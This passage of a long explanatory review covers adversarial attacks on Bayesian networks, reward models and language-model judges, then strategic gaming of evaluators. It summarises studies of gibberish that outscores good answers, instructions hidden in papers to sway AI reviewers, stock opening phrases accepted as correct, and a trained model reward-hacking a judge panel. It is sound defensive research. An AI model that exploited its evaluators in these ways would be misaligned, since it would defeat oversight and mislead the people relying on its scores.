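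With unlimited data and an unlimited number of neurons, a fully trained network predicts perfectly everywhere on that surface. Its loss is zero all along the surface, so an attacker moving along it has no slope to follow. Any slope must point away from the surface, where there are no data and equally good networks can differ. For any network that fits the data perfectly and slopes one way at a given picture, there is another that fits just as well and slopes the opposite way. If the two have the same prior probability, they get the same posterior weight and their slopes cancel. An attacker could then fool each sampled network separately but would find no slope in the average of their predictions.

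The same group later called the cancellation in the 2020 paper a conjecture. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues proved it for infinitely wide networks whose data lie on a flat surface, such as a plane. They expected it to hold approximately for data on many curved surfaces.

Even where the theorem holds, it gives limited protection. It guarantees a zero average slope only at points on the surface, and an attacker can leave the surface. Bortolussi and colleagues plotted a two-dimensional example in which all the data lie on one line. The average slope in the direction across the line was zero on the line but not away from it, so an attacker could take a small random step off the line and follow the slope from there. Carbone and colleagues acknowledged that no real network reaches the limit and that they had no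 rigorous way to tell how close a given network comes.

Their experiments nevertheless looked encouraging. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. They approximated the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which draws samples that approach the exact posterior if it runs long enough, and with variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution using much less computation. The attacker could change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The HMC network still classified 96.0% of 500 attacked digits correctly under FGSM and 97.0% under PGD.

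Random changes of the same size did more damage than the directed attacks, cutting accuracy to 85.0%. Carbone and colleagues took this as a sign that the slopes those attacks follow had vanished. A directed attack can also do worse than random noise because the attack itself is faulty. Either way, an attacker can use whichever method works best, so the network's true accuracy under attack was at most 85.0%.

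### What the recheck found

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found errors in the published code. One error was that softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, was applied twice. Bayesian networks apply it before averaging their predictions, and standard attack software then applies it again. With ten possible digits, a prediction that is certain then appears to have a probability of only 23%. The second softmax flattens the loss and weakens the attack.

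The code also averaged the slopes of the separate networks' losses, when it should have taken the slope of the averaged prediction's loss. This wastes effort on sampled networks that the attack has already fooled and whose further errors hardly change the average. Finally, some raw scores were so large that the computer rounded many slopes to exactly zero, which gave the attacker no direction to follow even though the network was still easy to fool.

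After correcting these errors, Feng and colleagues attacked the networks again:

| Posterior approximation and attack | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| HMC, PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference, FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Variational inference, PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because Feng and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3, the usual limit for MNIST, while Carbone and colleagues allowed only 0.1. Some of the drop must come from the larger changes, but other rechecks kept the limit the same and still found large effects. The attack code for a 2021 defence by Jiaru Zhang and colleagues targeted a single randomly chosen network instead of the average. Correcting the evaluation cut accuracy under FGSM from 25.30% to 8.63%, with changes of up to 0.3. The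 softmax and averaging errors also appeared in the code for a 2021 method of certified training. That code gave an HMC network 40% accuracy under attack on Fashion-MNIST, but Feng and colleagues would expect about 6% without the errors.

Feng and colleagues accepted the theoretical analysis of the infinite limit but doubted that it explained anything in the experiments. Bortolussi and colleagues' paper still reports robust networks, but the journal accepted it in March 2024, shortly before *Attacking Bayes* appeared, so it is not a reply. It also reports robustness to ZOO, an attack that estimates slopes by querying the network many times. Feng and colleagues reran only FGSM and PGD on these networks, so their recheck does not directly settle the ZOO result. Very large scores could also flatten the outputs that ZOO uses to estimate slopes, but this would need testing.

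Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks, using four ways to approximate the posterior. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of a network at each prediction and treats the resulting variety as samples from a posterior. Two kinds of variational inference work with distributions over the weights or over the functions that the weights produce. These are the results for a small image network under PGD:

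| Network | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% | 0.57% | 92.3% | 6.73% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% | 0.52% | 93.0% | 5.37% |
| Variational, over weights | 99.2% | 0.64% | 92.6% | 5.50% |
| Variational, over functions | 99.3% | 0.60% | 92.6% | 5.45% |
| Ordinary network | 99.3% | 1.10% | 92.3% | 8.02% |

The Bayesian networks did no better than the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a larger network scored between 4.2% and 5.3% under attack, whether or not it was Bayesian. Random guessing would score 10%. With smaller changes to the images, accuracy varied widely with random seeds and training settings, but the Bayesian networks still had no clear advantage.

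The weaker attack, FGSM, gave erratic results. On MNIST it left accuracy at 2.6% for variational inference over weights, 41.9% for variational inference over functions, and 37.2% for the ordinary network. Testing with FGSM alone could suggest that Bayesian networks are either much more fragile than ordinary ones or slightly more robust, depending on the inference method.

These results suggest that the sampled networks share weaknesses that averaging their predictions cannot remove. For the averaged prediction to fail on nearly every digit, the same small change to a picture has to mislead many of the sampled networks.

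### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

A Bayesian network might still be useful if it became unsure whenever someone attacked it. An agent could then refuse to act on the suspicious input. Researchers usually measure this uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when the averaged prediction is certain and highest when every answer is equally likely. Entropy has two parts:

uncertainty of the average = average uncertainty of each network + disagreement between networks.

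Suppose one sampled network gives a digit a 100% chance of being a 3, and another gives it a 100% chance of being an 8. All the uncertainty in their average prediction then comes from disagreement between them. If both networks instead give 3 and 8 equal chances, the total uncertainty is the same, but none of it comes from disagreement. Researchers hoped that adversarial examples, which lie off the surface formed by normal pictures, would cause disagreement.

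Smith and Gal reported in 2018 that disagreement could help detect attacked pictures of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found two faults in this experiment as well. The code clipped noisy comparison pictures, whose brightness values ran from 0 to 255, to the range from 0 to 1, which destroyed most of their content and made them look alike. It also processed clean, noisy and attacked pictures in separate batches, with a setting that let the network detect differences between the batches. After Feng and colleagues corrected these faults, the detector did no better than chance.

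Their own tests used equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, and the network rejected the ones it was least sure about. They averaged its accuracy on the remaining pictures over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. On this measure, a perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection would score 50%, and a detector that always rejected clean pictures first would score 12.5%. PGD pushed most of the methods well below 50%, although it was designed only to cause wrong answers. Pushing a picture far enough towards a wrong answer tends to make the network confident in that answer.

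Feng and colleagues then built a two-stage attack called PGD+, which first makes the prediction wrong and then takes further steps to lower the entropy, keeping the image within the same distance of the original. On MNIST, PGD+ lowered the scores to between 17.5% and 27.3% for the three approximations that need less computation. The HMC network scored 60.2%, so its uncertainty was still somewhat informative. On Fashion-MNIST, however, it scored 41.3%, worse than random rejection. A better approximation to the posterior seems to make the uncertainty harder to attack, but not impossible.

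An attacker can also make the network reject good inputs. Feng and colleagues tested the digit networks on a mixture of digits and clothing. A network's uncertainty should be high for clothing. Without an attack, the four methods scored about 84%. When the attacker altered only the clothing pictures to reduce this uncertainty, the networks accepted the clothing and rejected the digits. The score fell to 47.2% for HMC and to 15–20% for the other methods.

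In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) found a similar weakness in a digit-recognition network that they also tested on pictures of letters. Small changes to the images made the network very unsure about ordinary digits. Making the network confident about letters was harder, but changes of the same overall size nearly removed the difference in uncertainty between letters and digits.

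They also found cases where the uncertainty was hard to attack. In a linear model with 1,000 data points and two unrelated features, nearly all the uncertainty came from noise in the outcomes, which changing the features could not affect. With ten data points, the attacker could raise the uncertainty by moving an input away from the data. The attack also worked with 1,000 points when the two features were almost copies of each other, because the data contained little information about what happens when those features differ.

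### A winery and its expected value

Arce and colleagues designed their attack for a wider class of targets than wrong labels, and this class includes expected utility. Let x be the features that an agent observes and y an outcome it is uncertain about. The attacker picks any function g(x, y) and a target value G*, and then looks for a small change to the features that minimises

(posterior expectation of g(x′, y) − G*)².

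The attack moves the average prediction if g is the outcome itself, and the expected utility if g is a utility function. The attacker needs samples from the agent's posterior but no exact formula for it. The method uses one set of samples to estimate the gap between the current expectation and the target, and another to estimate the slope of the expectation. Because the two sets are independent, the product of the two estimates is correct on average.

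The main example involves a winery that sends quality indicators to a rating agency. The agency has a Bayesian neural network trained on a public data set of white wines, each with 11 chemical measurements and a quality score. It values a wine of quality y at

exp(y²/100) − production cost.

The winery knows the true indicators but reports slightly different ones. An honest report would give an expected value of about 1.4. The winery raises this to its target of 3 by changing the 11 reported numbers by a total distance of 0.5. The wine and the agency's posterior stay the same.

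Leaving aside production cost, this formula values a wine of quality 6 at 1.43 and a wine of quality 8 at 1.90. A wine would need a quality of about 10.5 to be certain of a value of 3, but the scores in the data run only from 3 to 8. The attack therefore pushes the estimate higher than any wine in the data could justify. The network can make such a prediction because it models quality as normally distributed, with no upper limit. An agency that capped quality at 8 would never value a wine above 1.90, though the winery could still gain by aiming for that figure.

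The misreporting can also be concentrated in a few indicators. When Arce and colleagues limited the sum of all the changes to 0.3, the attack altered only six of the 11 indicators, and two of them accounted for 86% of the total change. An agency could partly protect itself by measuring those two independently. In another version, the winery tried to double the predicted quality and increase the uncertainty. With a change of 0.7, the probability of a quality above 7.5 rose from almost zero to more than 0.9.

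The winery's attack is more relevant to the expected-utility estimate than any attack on digits, but the agency knows its value function and is unsure only about quality. An agent with several value hypotheses is also unsure about the function. The method still applies if y is the value of an option, the posterior covers the hypotheses, and the estimate changes smoothly with the option's features.

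### What an attacker can do with partial knowledge

In most of these experiments the attacker had white-box access, including samples from the posterior. Arce and colleagues also tested several gray-box attackers on the wine network, each allowed a change of 0.5. An attacker who had all the training data but assumed the wrong network architecture did almost as well as one with full access. The others missed the target by varying amounts:

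| What the attacker knew | Typical distance from the target of 3 |
|---|---|
| The seven most informative indicators | 0.43 |
| A third of the training data | 0.73 |
| The seven least informative indicators | 1.36 |

An honest report starts about 1.6 below the target. Knowing the seven best indicators closes roughly three-quarters of that gap, and having a third of the data closes a little over half. The attack based on the seven worst indicators closes only about 15%, so Arce and colleagues' description of it as reasonably effective seems generous.

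Attacks on the whole predicted distribution had mixed results. On the wine network, they transferred well unless the attacker knew only the least informative indicators. In a simpler linear model, the attacker's prior and data sample differed from the agent's. Small attacks on the mean still worked about as well as with full access, but the attacker could not find a successful attack on the uncertainty at any strength. An attacker who wants to raise an estimate may therefore need to know less than one who also has to control the agent's uncertainty.

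Arce and colleagues suggest that a gray-box attacker should itself average over models. It would list the models the agent might be using, give each a probability, and look for a change that works well on average. If it could see some of the agent's answers, it could update those probabilities and improve the attack.

### Newer tests and larger models

Later work has mostly confirmed that undefended Bayesian networks are vulnerable. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) found that attacks cut one such network's accuracy on digits from 96% to 6%, while a network trained on a mixture of attacks was still 70% accurate under attack. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) builds possible attacks into the posterior and proves limits on the resulting error, but mainly for linear models.

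Evidence on whether attacks raise a model's uncertainty is less consistent. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested CLIP, a much larger model that matches pictures with text and is not Bayesian. The attacker could change each pixel by only one step on a 255-step brightness scale. On most of 16 data sets, CLIP became more certain under attack while giving wrong answers. But *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports that uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout rose sharply when a face classifier was attacked, and recommends using it as a warning signal. The attacks in that test included FGSM and PGD, which are designed to reduce accuracy. An attacker who knew about the warning signal could try to suppress it, as PGD+ does.

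A similar caution applies to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), which compares an ordinary network with one designed to express uncertainty. On two photographs that both networks got wrong, the ordinary network's confidence was 86.9% and 94.95%, and the other's was 32.93% and 3.96%. The photographs came from ImageNet-A, a collection of natural pictures that classifiers often get wrong. Nobody had altered them to fool the network under test, so the lower confidences show better behaviour on hard cases but not resistance to an attacker.

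Newer detectors check for other signs of an attack. *USAD* (2026) compares the spread of a group of inputs in the network's internal features with that of clean inputs. It also adds a little random noise to each input and measures how much its features move, since attacked inputs are expected to be less stable. These checks may catch attacks that only lower entropy, but an attacker who knows about them could search for inputs that also pass them, and a convincing test would have to allow this.

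Most direct evidence about Bayesian networks still comes from small models. The HMC network in Feng and colleagues' own tests had about 100,000 weights, because HMC requires too much computation for large networks without a supercomputer. The wine network had a single hidden layer of three neurons. A much larger network with a nearly exact posterior might behave differently. The experiments also used images and tables of numbers, where an attacker can change any value slightly and follow a gradient. Someone writing a plan or an answer has to change whole words, so attacks on models that score text often need other search methods.

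## Can reward models be fooled into giving high scores?

Reward models can be fooled into giving high scores, although having to change whole words makes an attacker's search harder. In 2025 and 2026, researchers got leading reward models to give high scores to answers that any reader would reject, including long passages of gibberish. Most of these attacks needed only the scores, not access to the model's internals.

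### What the comparisons leave open

Training a reward model means fitting its scores to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose the model gives 2.0 to the answer a person chose and 1.5 to the one they rejected. The gap of 0.5 implies a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or 62%, that a person would prefer the chosen answer. The loss for the comparison is the negative logarithm of that probability, 0.47. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap, and it pushes in proportion to the probability the model gives to the rejected answer, here 38%. Once the gap reaches 3, that probability is 5% and the push has almost stopped.

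The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 101.5 would give the same loss as scores of 2.0 and 1.5. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't make the model fit the data any worse.

Text that appears in no comparison doesn't enter the loss. Most reward models compute the score as a weighted sum of features that a language model extracts from the text. A model might have one feature for accuracy, one for politeness, and one that responds only to garbled text. If every answer in the data is readable, the garbled-text feature is zero on both sides of every comparison, so the training loss is the same whether its weight is 0 or 50. In a real network the features overlap, so training does shift the scores of garbled text, but the data contains no human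 judgements of what those scores should be.

Eisenstein and colleagues showed that reward models trained on the same data can be about equally accurate and still prefer different outputs. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest models agreed with people 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points between models. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time.

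### High scores for gibberish

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched for text that a reward model badly overrates. They trained an attacking language model by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores as its reward. The attacking model wrote an ordinary answer to a prompt, and a fixed rule then swapped the answer's tokens (numbered words or pieces of words) for others. One version of the rule looked up the token numbers in a different model's list, and the other used a randomly shuffled list. Both versions turned fluent answers into a jumble of word fragments, code and punctuation from several languages.

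The target scored the jumbled version of each answer, and the attacking model became more likely to write answers whose jumbled versions scored well. Because the rule stayed the same, all the improvement came from the attacking model learning what to write. A language model normally produces readable text, and the swap let the search reach unreadable text as well. The attacker never saw the target's parameters or gradients.

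Zhang and colleagues mainly attacked a Llama-based Skywork reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. They also attacked a related model built on Qwen. They trained on 10,000 prompts from real users and tested on 100 others, with eight answers to each. For comparison, they had GPT-5 answer the same test prompts.

| Text scored | Llama-based model, mean score | Share beating GPT-5 | Qwen-based model, mean score | Share beating GPT-5 |
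|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Attack using another model's list | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attack using a shuffled list | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

One test prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The Llama-based model scored GPT-5's story 30.63 and the gibberish 43.75. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to odds of about 500,000 to 1 that a person would prefer the gibberish.

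Nonsense alone did not earn high scores from the target. Random tokens scored far below GPT-5's answers, and the shuffled list scored even lower before any training, averaging −18.15. The attacking model had to find particular patterns, and these worked only in long answers. When Zhang and colleagues truncated the answers from the other-list attack, the Llama-based model gave the first 1,792 tokens only about 7 points, while the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30. A tighter length limit would have stopped those answers, though an attacker could train under the limit from the start.

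RewardBench 2 tests whether a model scores a good answer above worse ones. The Skywork model may well deserve its high rank, but that rank is evidence of how well it orders the benchmark's answers, not of how it scores text that someone has optimised against it. Adding random nonsense to the benchmark would not have exposed the problem, because the model passes that test. The experiment had only two target models, both from one developer, so it can't show whether higher-ranked models are more or less robust than others.

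A person would spot this gibberish at once, and a simple fluency check would probably catch it too. The attack is a serious threat mainly where the score alone determines the outcome, for example when a system picks the highest-scoring of many submitted answers and nobody reads them.

### Attacks in readable text

An attacker can also fool a reward model with readable text. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an attacking model against a target reward model and used a second reward model as a check. The attacking model received the highest reward for answers that the target scored above its average for ordinary answers but the second model scored very low. The second model's low score suggested that the answer was bad and that the target was overrating it.

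The researchers attacked three of the best reward models of the time. Four people compared 50 attack answers per method with ordinary ones, without knowing which method had produced which answer. An attack succeeded if the reward model gave the higher score to the answer that people thought was worse.

| Target | Success of the trained attack | Success of swapping in synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% |
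| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 18% |

Each targeted reward model had a different weakness. One overrated answers that only repeated the prompt, another missed nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the largest gave high scores to answers without punctuation. Attacks transferred weakly to the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models.

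The method partly guarantees that result, so it is weaker support for averaging several reward models than it seems. The attacking model received more reward when the other reward model gave a low score, which discouraged text that would fool both. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss bad answers that all the models overrate.

### Training against the attacks

The same experiment suggests a defence. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 comparisons to the training data, each marking an ordinary answer as better than an attack answer, and retrained the reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. The procedure took about three times as much computing as ordinary training. Adding more attack examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

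The defended model scored 84.0% on the original RewardBench, and the undefended one scored 83.3%. The defence completely changed the outcome of the attack but barely changed the benchmark score. This is stronger evidence than the failure of any one top-ranked model that benchmark accuracy and robustness are separate properties.

A defence that stops one attack may do little against others. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this for reward models and for search engines' ranking models, which also give texts scores. They tried five kinds of training:

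- small typing errors and moved or repeated words;
- token swaps chosen with the help of the model's own gradients, a method called HotFlip;
- PGD, the gradient attack used on images, applied to the numbers that represent each token inside the model;
- unrelated sentences inserted into an answer;
- paraphrases, which the model learned to score like the originals.

In the first, second and fourth kinds, the model was penalized if the altered text scored higher than the original. Paraphrasing gave little protection, so Tamber and colleagues left it out of a combined version that used the other four.

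They then attacked a reward model with 3 billion parameters on 100 prompts. The attacker kept editing the worse of two answers until it outscored the better one, testing up to 256 edited versions at each of up to 512 steps. An attack that inserted an irrelevant sentence into a good answer counted as a success if it raised the answer's score.

| Attack | Used in the combined training? | Success before | Success after | Average steps before | Average steps after |
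|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and moved words | Yes | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Swaps chosen with gradients | Yes | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Natural-looking swaps proposed by another language model | No | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |
| Inserted sentences | Yes | 2.33% | 0.03% | – | – |

The averages count a failed attack as 512 steps. With swaps that the training had not included, the attacker needed about 70% more steps but still nearly always succeeded. This attack needs no access to the model's gradients, so an outsider could use it.

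Gains from training carried over better between some of the other attacks. Training on gradient-guided swaps alone cut the success rate of typing errors from 93.3% to 73.7%, training on inserted sentences cut it to 85.0%, and PGD training cut it to 89.0%. Stronger PGD training did not reliably help against inserted sentences.

The defence reduced accuracy only slightly on ordinary benchmarks, where the combined model matched the preferred choices 62.9% of the time, compared with 63.3% before. When Tamber and colleagues used the combined model to train a language model, a model judge rated the result slightly better than one trained with the undefended version.

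The attacker had a large budget and could score up to about 131,000 texts for each answer. Tamber and colleagues warn that testing with smaller budgets can make a model look much safer than it is. They did not test the kind of gibberish studied by Zhang and colleagues, who leave training against it to future work. The results so far suggest that adversarial training would help against gibberish if it included similar examples, and that an attacker would then look for other ways to fool the model.

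### Do several averaged models do better?

An attacker who fools one reward model may not fool the average of several. Thomas Coste and colleagues argued in 2023 that such ensembles are effective against over-optimisation, using preferences generated by another model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preferences and were less optimistic. They raised the scores by choosing the best of many answers or by training the language model to score higher. Their experiments didn't include an outside attacker, but the results still show whether the reward models in an ensemble made the same mistakes.

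Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models that were pretrained separately with ensembles that shared pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning. Each ensemble picked the best of many summaries, and a larger reward model compared that pick with the starting model's summary. The larger model preferred the pick 90% of the time with separate pretraining, 87.3% with shared pretraining, and 85.3% when a single reward model made the choice. Averaging therefore helped, and it helped more when the models were pretrained separately.

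Even separately pretrained reward models in an ensemble overrated some of the same features. A language model trained against the ensemble's average wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Another doubled the length of its summaries. Training against individual members produced the same habits. Some follow-up work around 2024 reduced the computation ensembles need by varying only the fine-tuning, but this keeps the members more alike.

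Newer studies put a number on the overlap. If J models make errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is about as reliable as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measured this for four reward models and got about 1.5. They also had five models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, written by a small language model that was usually wrong. The ensemble's mean picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with about 7.2% for the average single model. A perfect selector would have reached 36.7%. None of the cleverer ways of combining the scores, such as taking the lowest or giving less weight to models with correlated errors, clearly beat the plain mean.

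*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a compatible theoretical result. It proves that ensembles reduce the problem when their members are unbiased, but notes that developers often fine-tune all members from the same base model, which tends to give them the same errors.

The size of the scores also matters when an ensemble averages them. In the shuffled-list attack, the Llama-based model scored the gibberish about 26 points above GPT-5's answers on average, and random tokens about 21 points below them. Suppose an attacker's text scores 26 points above a good answer on one member of an ensemble and, like random tokens, 21 points below it on every other member. The text's mean score would still be 2.5 points higher than the good answer's with two models, but about 5 points lower with three. Limiting how extreme any one score can be would help a small ensemble.

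A capable attacker, however, would train on the mean itself and look for text that fools several members at once. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) comes close to testing this, although the optimiser was again the model in training, not an outsider. It used a panel of language models to evaluate solutions to mathematics problems. The trained model's accuracy improved at first, but later the panel's reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the model seemed to have found strategies that worked on the whole panel. Using several dissimilar models probably makes an attack harder, but a patient attacker could still succeed.

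### Explicitly Bayesian reward models

In the simplest case, averaging a reward model's score over a proper posterior, instead of over a handful of networks, gives the same score as a single model. When only the weights on a text's features are uncertain, the average score depends only on their posterior means, because the score is a weighted sum. The usual way to build this posterior, a Laplace approximation on the final layer, centres it on the weights that ordinary training found, so the average equals the ordinary score for gibberish as well as for good answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about training, where using the posterior mean gives the ordinary update. An attack that inflates the single model's score therefore inflates this kind of expected-utility estimate by the same amount.

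The posterior does add a measure of uncertainty, which an ordinary Bradley–Terry score lacks. What a system does with it can help or hurt. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive two ways of feeding an uncertain score into training. If the score is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they are

μ + σ²/(2β) and μ − σ²/(2β),

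where β controls how strongly training holds the language model to its starting point.

The formula with the plus sign comes from a standard Bayesian treatment of reinforcement learning, and it raises uncertain scores. Suppose a strange answer has mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and an ordinary one has a certain score of 6. With β = 1, the plus sign raises the strange answer to 7, so it wins. The ordinary answer wins under the plain mean, which ignores uncertainty, and under the formula with the minus sign, which lowers the strange answer to 3. A system that used the plus sign to choose among outsiders' answers would reward them for being strange, because a posterior tends to be widest on unusual text. The minus sign is more cautious, but it helps only if the posterior is wide where the mean is wrong. Hahami and colleagues' paper is theoretical and tests neither formula against an attacker.

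Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, also changed the features. Their model describes each answer by a few active factors and gives each factor a weight, with probability distributions over both the factors and the weights. This is meant to keep the score from depending on incidental features such as length. They report substantially less over-optimisation by the language model in training and better results on unfamiliar data.

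This is encouraging, but a deliberate attacker might be able to exploit the design. All the factors and weights are zero or positive, so a bad feature can never subtract points. The score also has no upper limit, and text that strongly activates several factors at once might score very well even if it makes no sense. Nobody seems to have tested this yet by training an attacker on a Bayesian reward model's average score.

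### Language models as judges

Many developers ask a general language model to grade answers instead of training a separate reward model. Such a judge can mistake text in an answer for its instructions. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) studied how authors who want a paper accepted might hide instructions to an AI reviewer in it. The hidden text moved several models' scores from clear rejection towards acceptance. The strongest models partly resisted, but their scores still drifted upwards.

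Some judges accept answers with no content at all. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges a question, the correct answer and a submitted answer, and asked whether the submission was right. The submissions were ten very short strings, such as stock opening phrases with no solution after them. These are the results on one set of questions from many subjects:

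| Judge | Accepted, average over ten strings | Accepted, worst string |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

All of these judges date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the figures do not describe current models. Larger judges were often easier to fool than medium-sized ones. Asking a judge to reason step by step or taking a majority vote over several attempts did not reliably help, and sometimes made judges easier to fool. Leaving the question out of the judge's instructions made them much harder to fool.

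Zhao and colleagues also retrained two judges on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 model-written answers cut to their first sentence and labelled wrong. In most tests, the retrained judges accepted almost none of the empty answers, although the larger judge still accepted some of them about 5% of the time on one set of questions. The smaller judge agreed with human graders as well as before. The test strings did not appear in the new training data, so the defence carried over to new examples of the same kind of attack. Tamber and colleagues found much weaker gains against different kinds of attack.

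Attacks adapted to the judge work better than fixed strings. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test of 15 attacks and seven defences on 12 judges, which found weaknesses across many tasks and types of model. Changing only the judge's prompt template shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Ordinary attacks failed against Alibaba's commercial judging service, but an attack that combined optimised text with long irrelevant padding raised the service's average subscores from about 1.5 to over 6.0.

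Attacks on judges also seem to transfer well. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), between 50.5% and 62.6% of attacks on one open model also worked on another. Between a quarter and just under half of the attacks worked on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are both several generations old. Attacks may transfer better between judges than between reward models because many attacks on judges are commands, which all the judges have learned to follow. An attacker could then practise on a freely available model before attacking a judge it can't query.

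High transfer makes panels of judges less useful. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how independent such a panel is without any attacker. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which by the formula above makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. When the task was to pick the better of two answers, the figure was 2.0. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

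Smarter ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost because of this overlap, even with access to the correct answers. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they agreed. A unanimous vote is therefore much weaker protection than it looks, even when no one is trying to cheat.

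## What happens when other agents propose the plans?

A score matters most when it decides which bid wins, which product an assistant buys or which paper a conference accepts. The people who supply these options want theirs chosen, and many can work out what raises a score. Computer scientists have modelled this situation since well before AI evaluators became common. In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured how far sellers and authors can shift an AI evaluator's judgement.

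### Meeting a published threshold

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game with two moves. The chooser publishes a rule that accepts or rejects applicants according to their features. Each applicant then decides whether to change its features, at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 to an applicant and rejection −1, so an applicant will change its features to gain acceptance whenever that costs less than 2. The paper's opening example is a school that knows pupils do better when their parents own many books. If the school starts counting books, parents can fill an attic with unread ones.

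Suppose a foundation estimates how much good each tutoring charity does and gives £20,000 to every charity that scores at least 60. A charity can raise its score by training its tutors, at £1,200 a point, or by paying a consultant to choose better anecdotes, at £1,000 a point. A charity with an honest score of 45 needs 15 more points. Training would cost £18,000 and the consultant £15,000, so the charity hires the consultant and teaches no better than before. Any charity will spend up to £20,000 to win the grant, and that much buys 20 points from the consultant, so every charity with an honest score above 40 gets the grant.

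The foundation can correct for this by raising the threshold to 80. Only charities with honest scores above 60 will then find the grant worth pursuing. Hardt and colleagues prove that this kind of correction works whenever costs are separable, which roughly means that each set of features can be assigned a number, and the cost of changing features is the new number minus the old one. An algorithm can then find a nearly optimal threshold from a limited number of labelled examples. With arbitrary costs, finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in the worst case. Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on 7,076 short posts from a Brazilian review site, half of them spam, and simulated spammers altering their posts. The method beat a standard classifier even when the spammers gamed only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

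The correction costs honest applicants money. A charity with an honest score of 70 used to qualify without spending anything, but now has to spend £10,000, half its grant, to reach 80. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) shows that stricter rules of this kind benefit the institution at the expense of the people it judges.

The correction also fails when some applicants can game the score more cheaply than others. A charity with a gifted writer on staff might pay only £500 for each point it gains by gaming, and get in with an honest score of 41. A charity with an honest score of 62 that refuses to game would need £21,600 of training to reach 80, so it would stay out.

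An agent that picks the option with the highest expected-utility estimate faces the same problem, except that the threshold is the best rival's score. To exploit such an agent, a charity needs only the scoring rule and a way to raise its score that costs less than doing better work, whereas the builder in the theatre example had to know what the owner wanted.

### When gaming still serves the chooser

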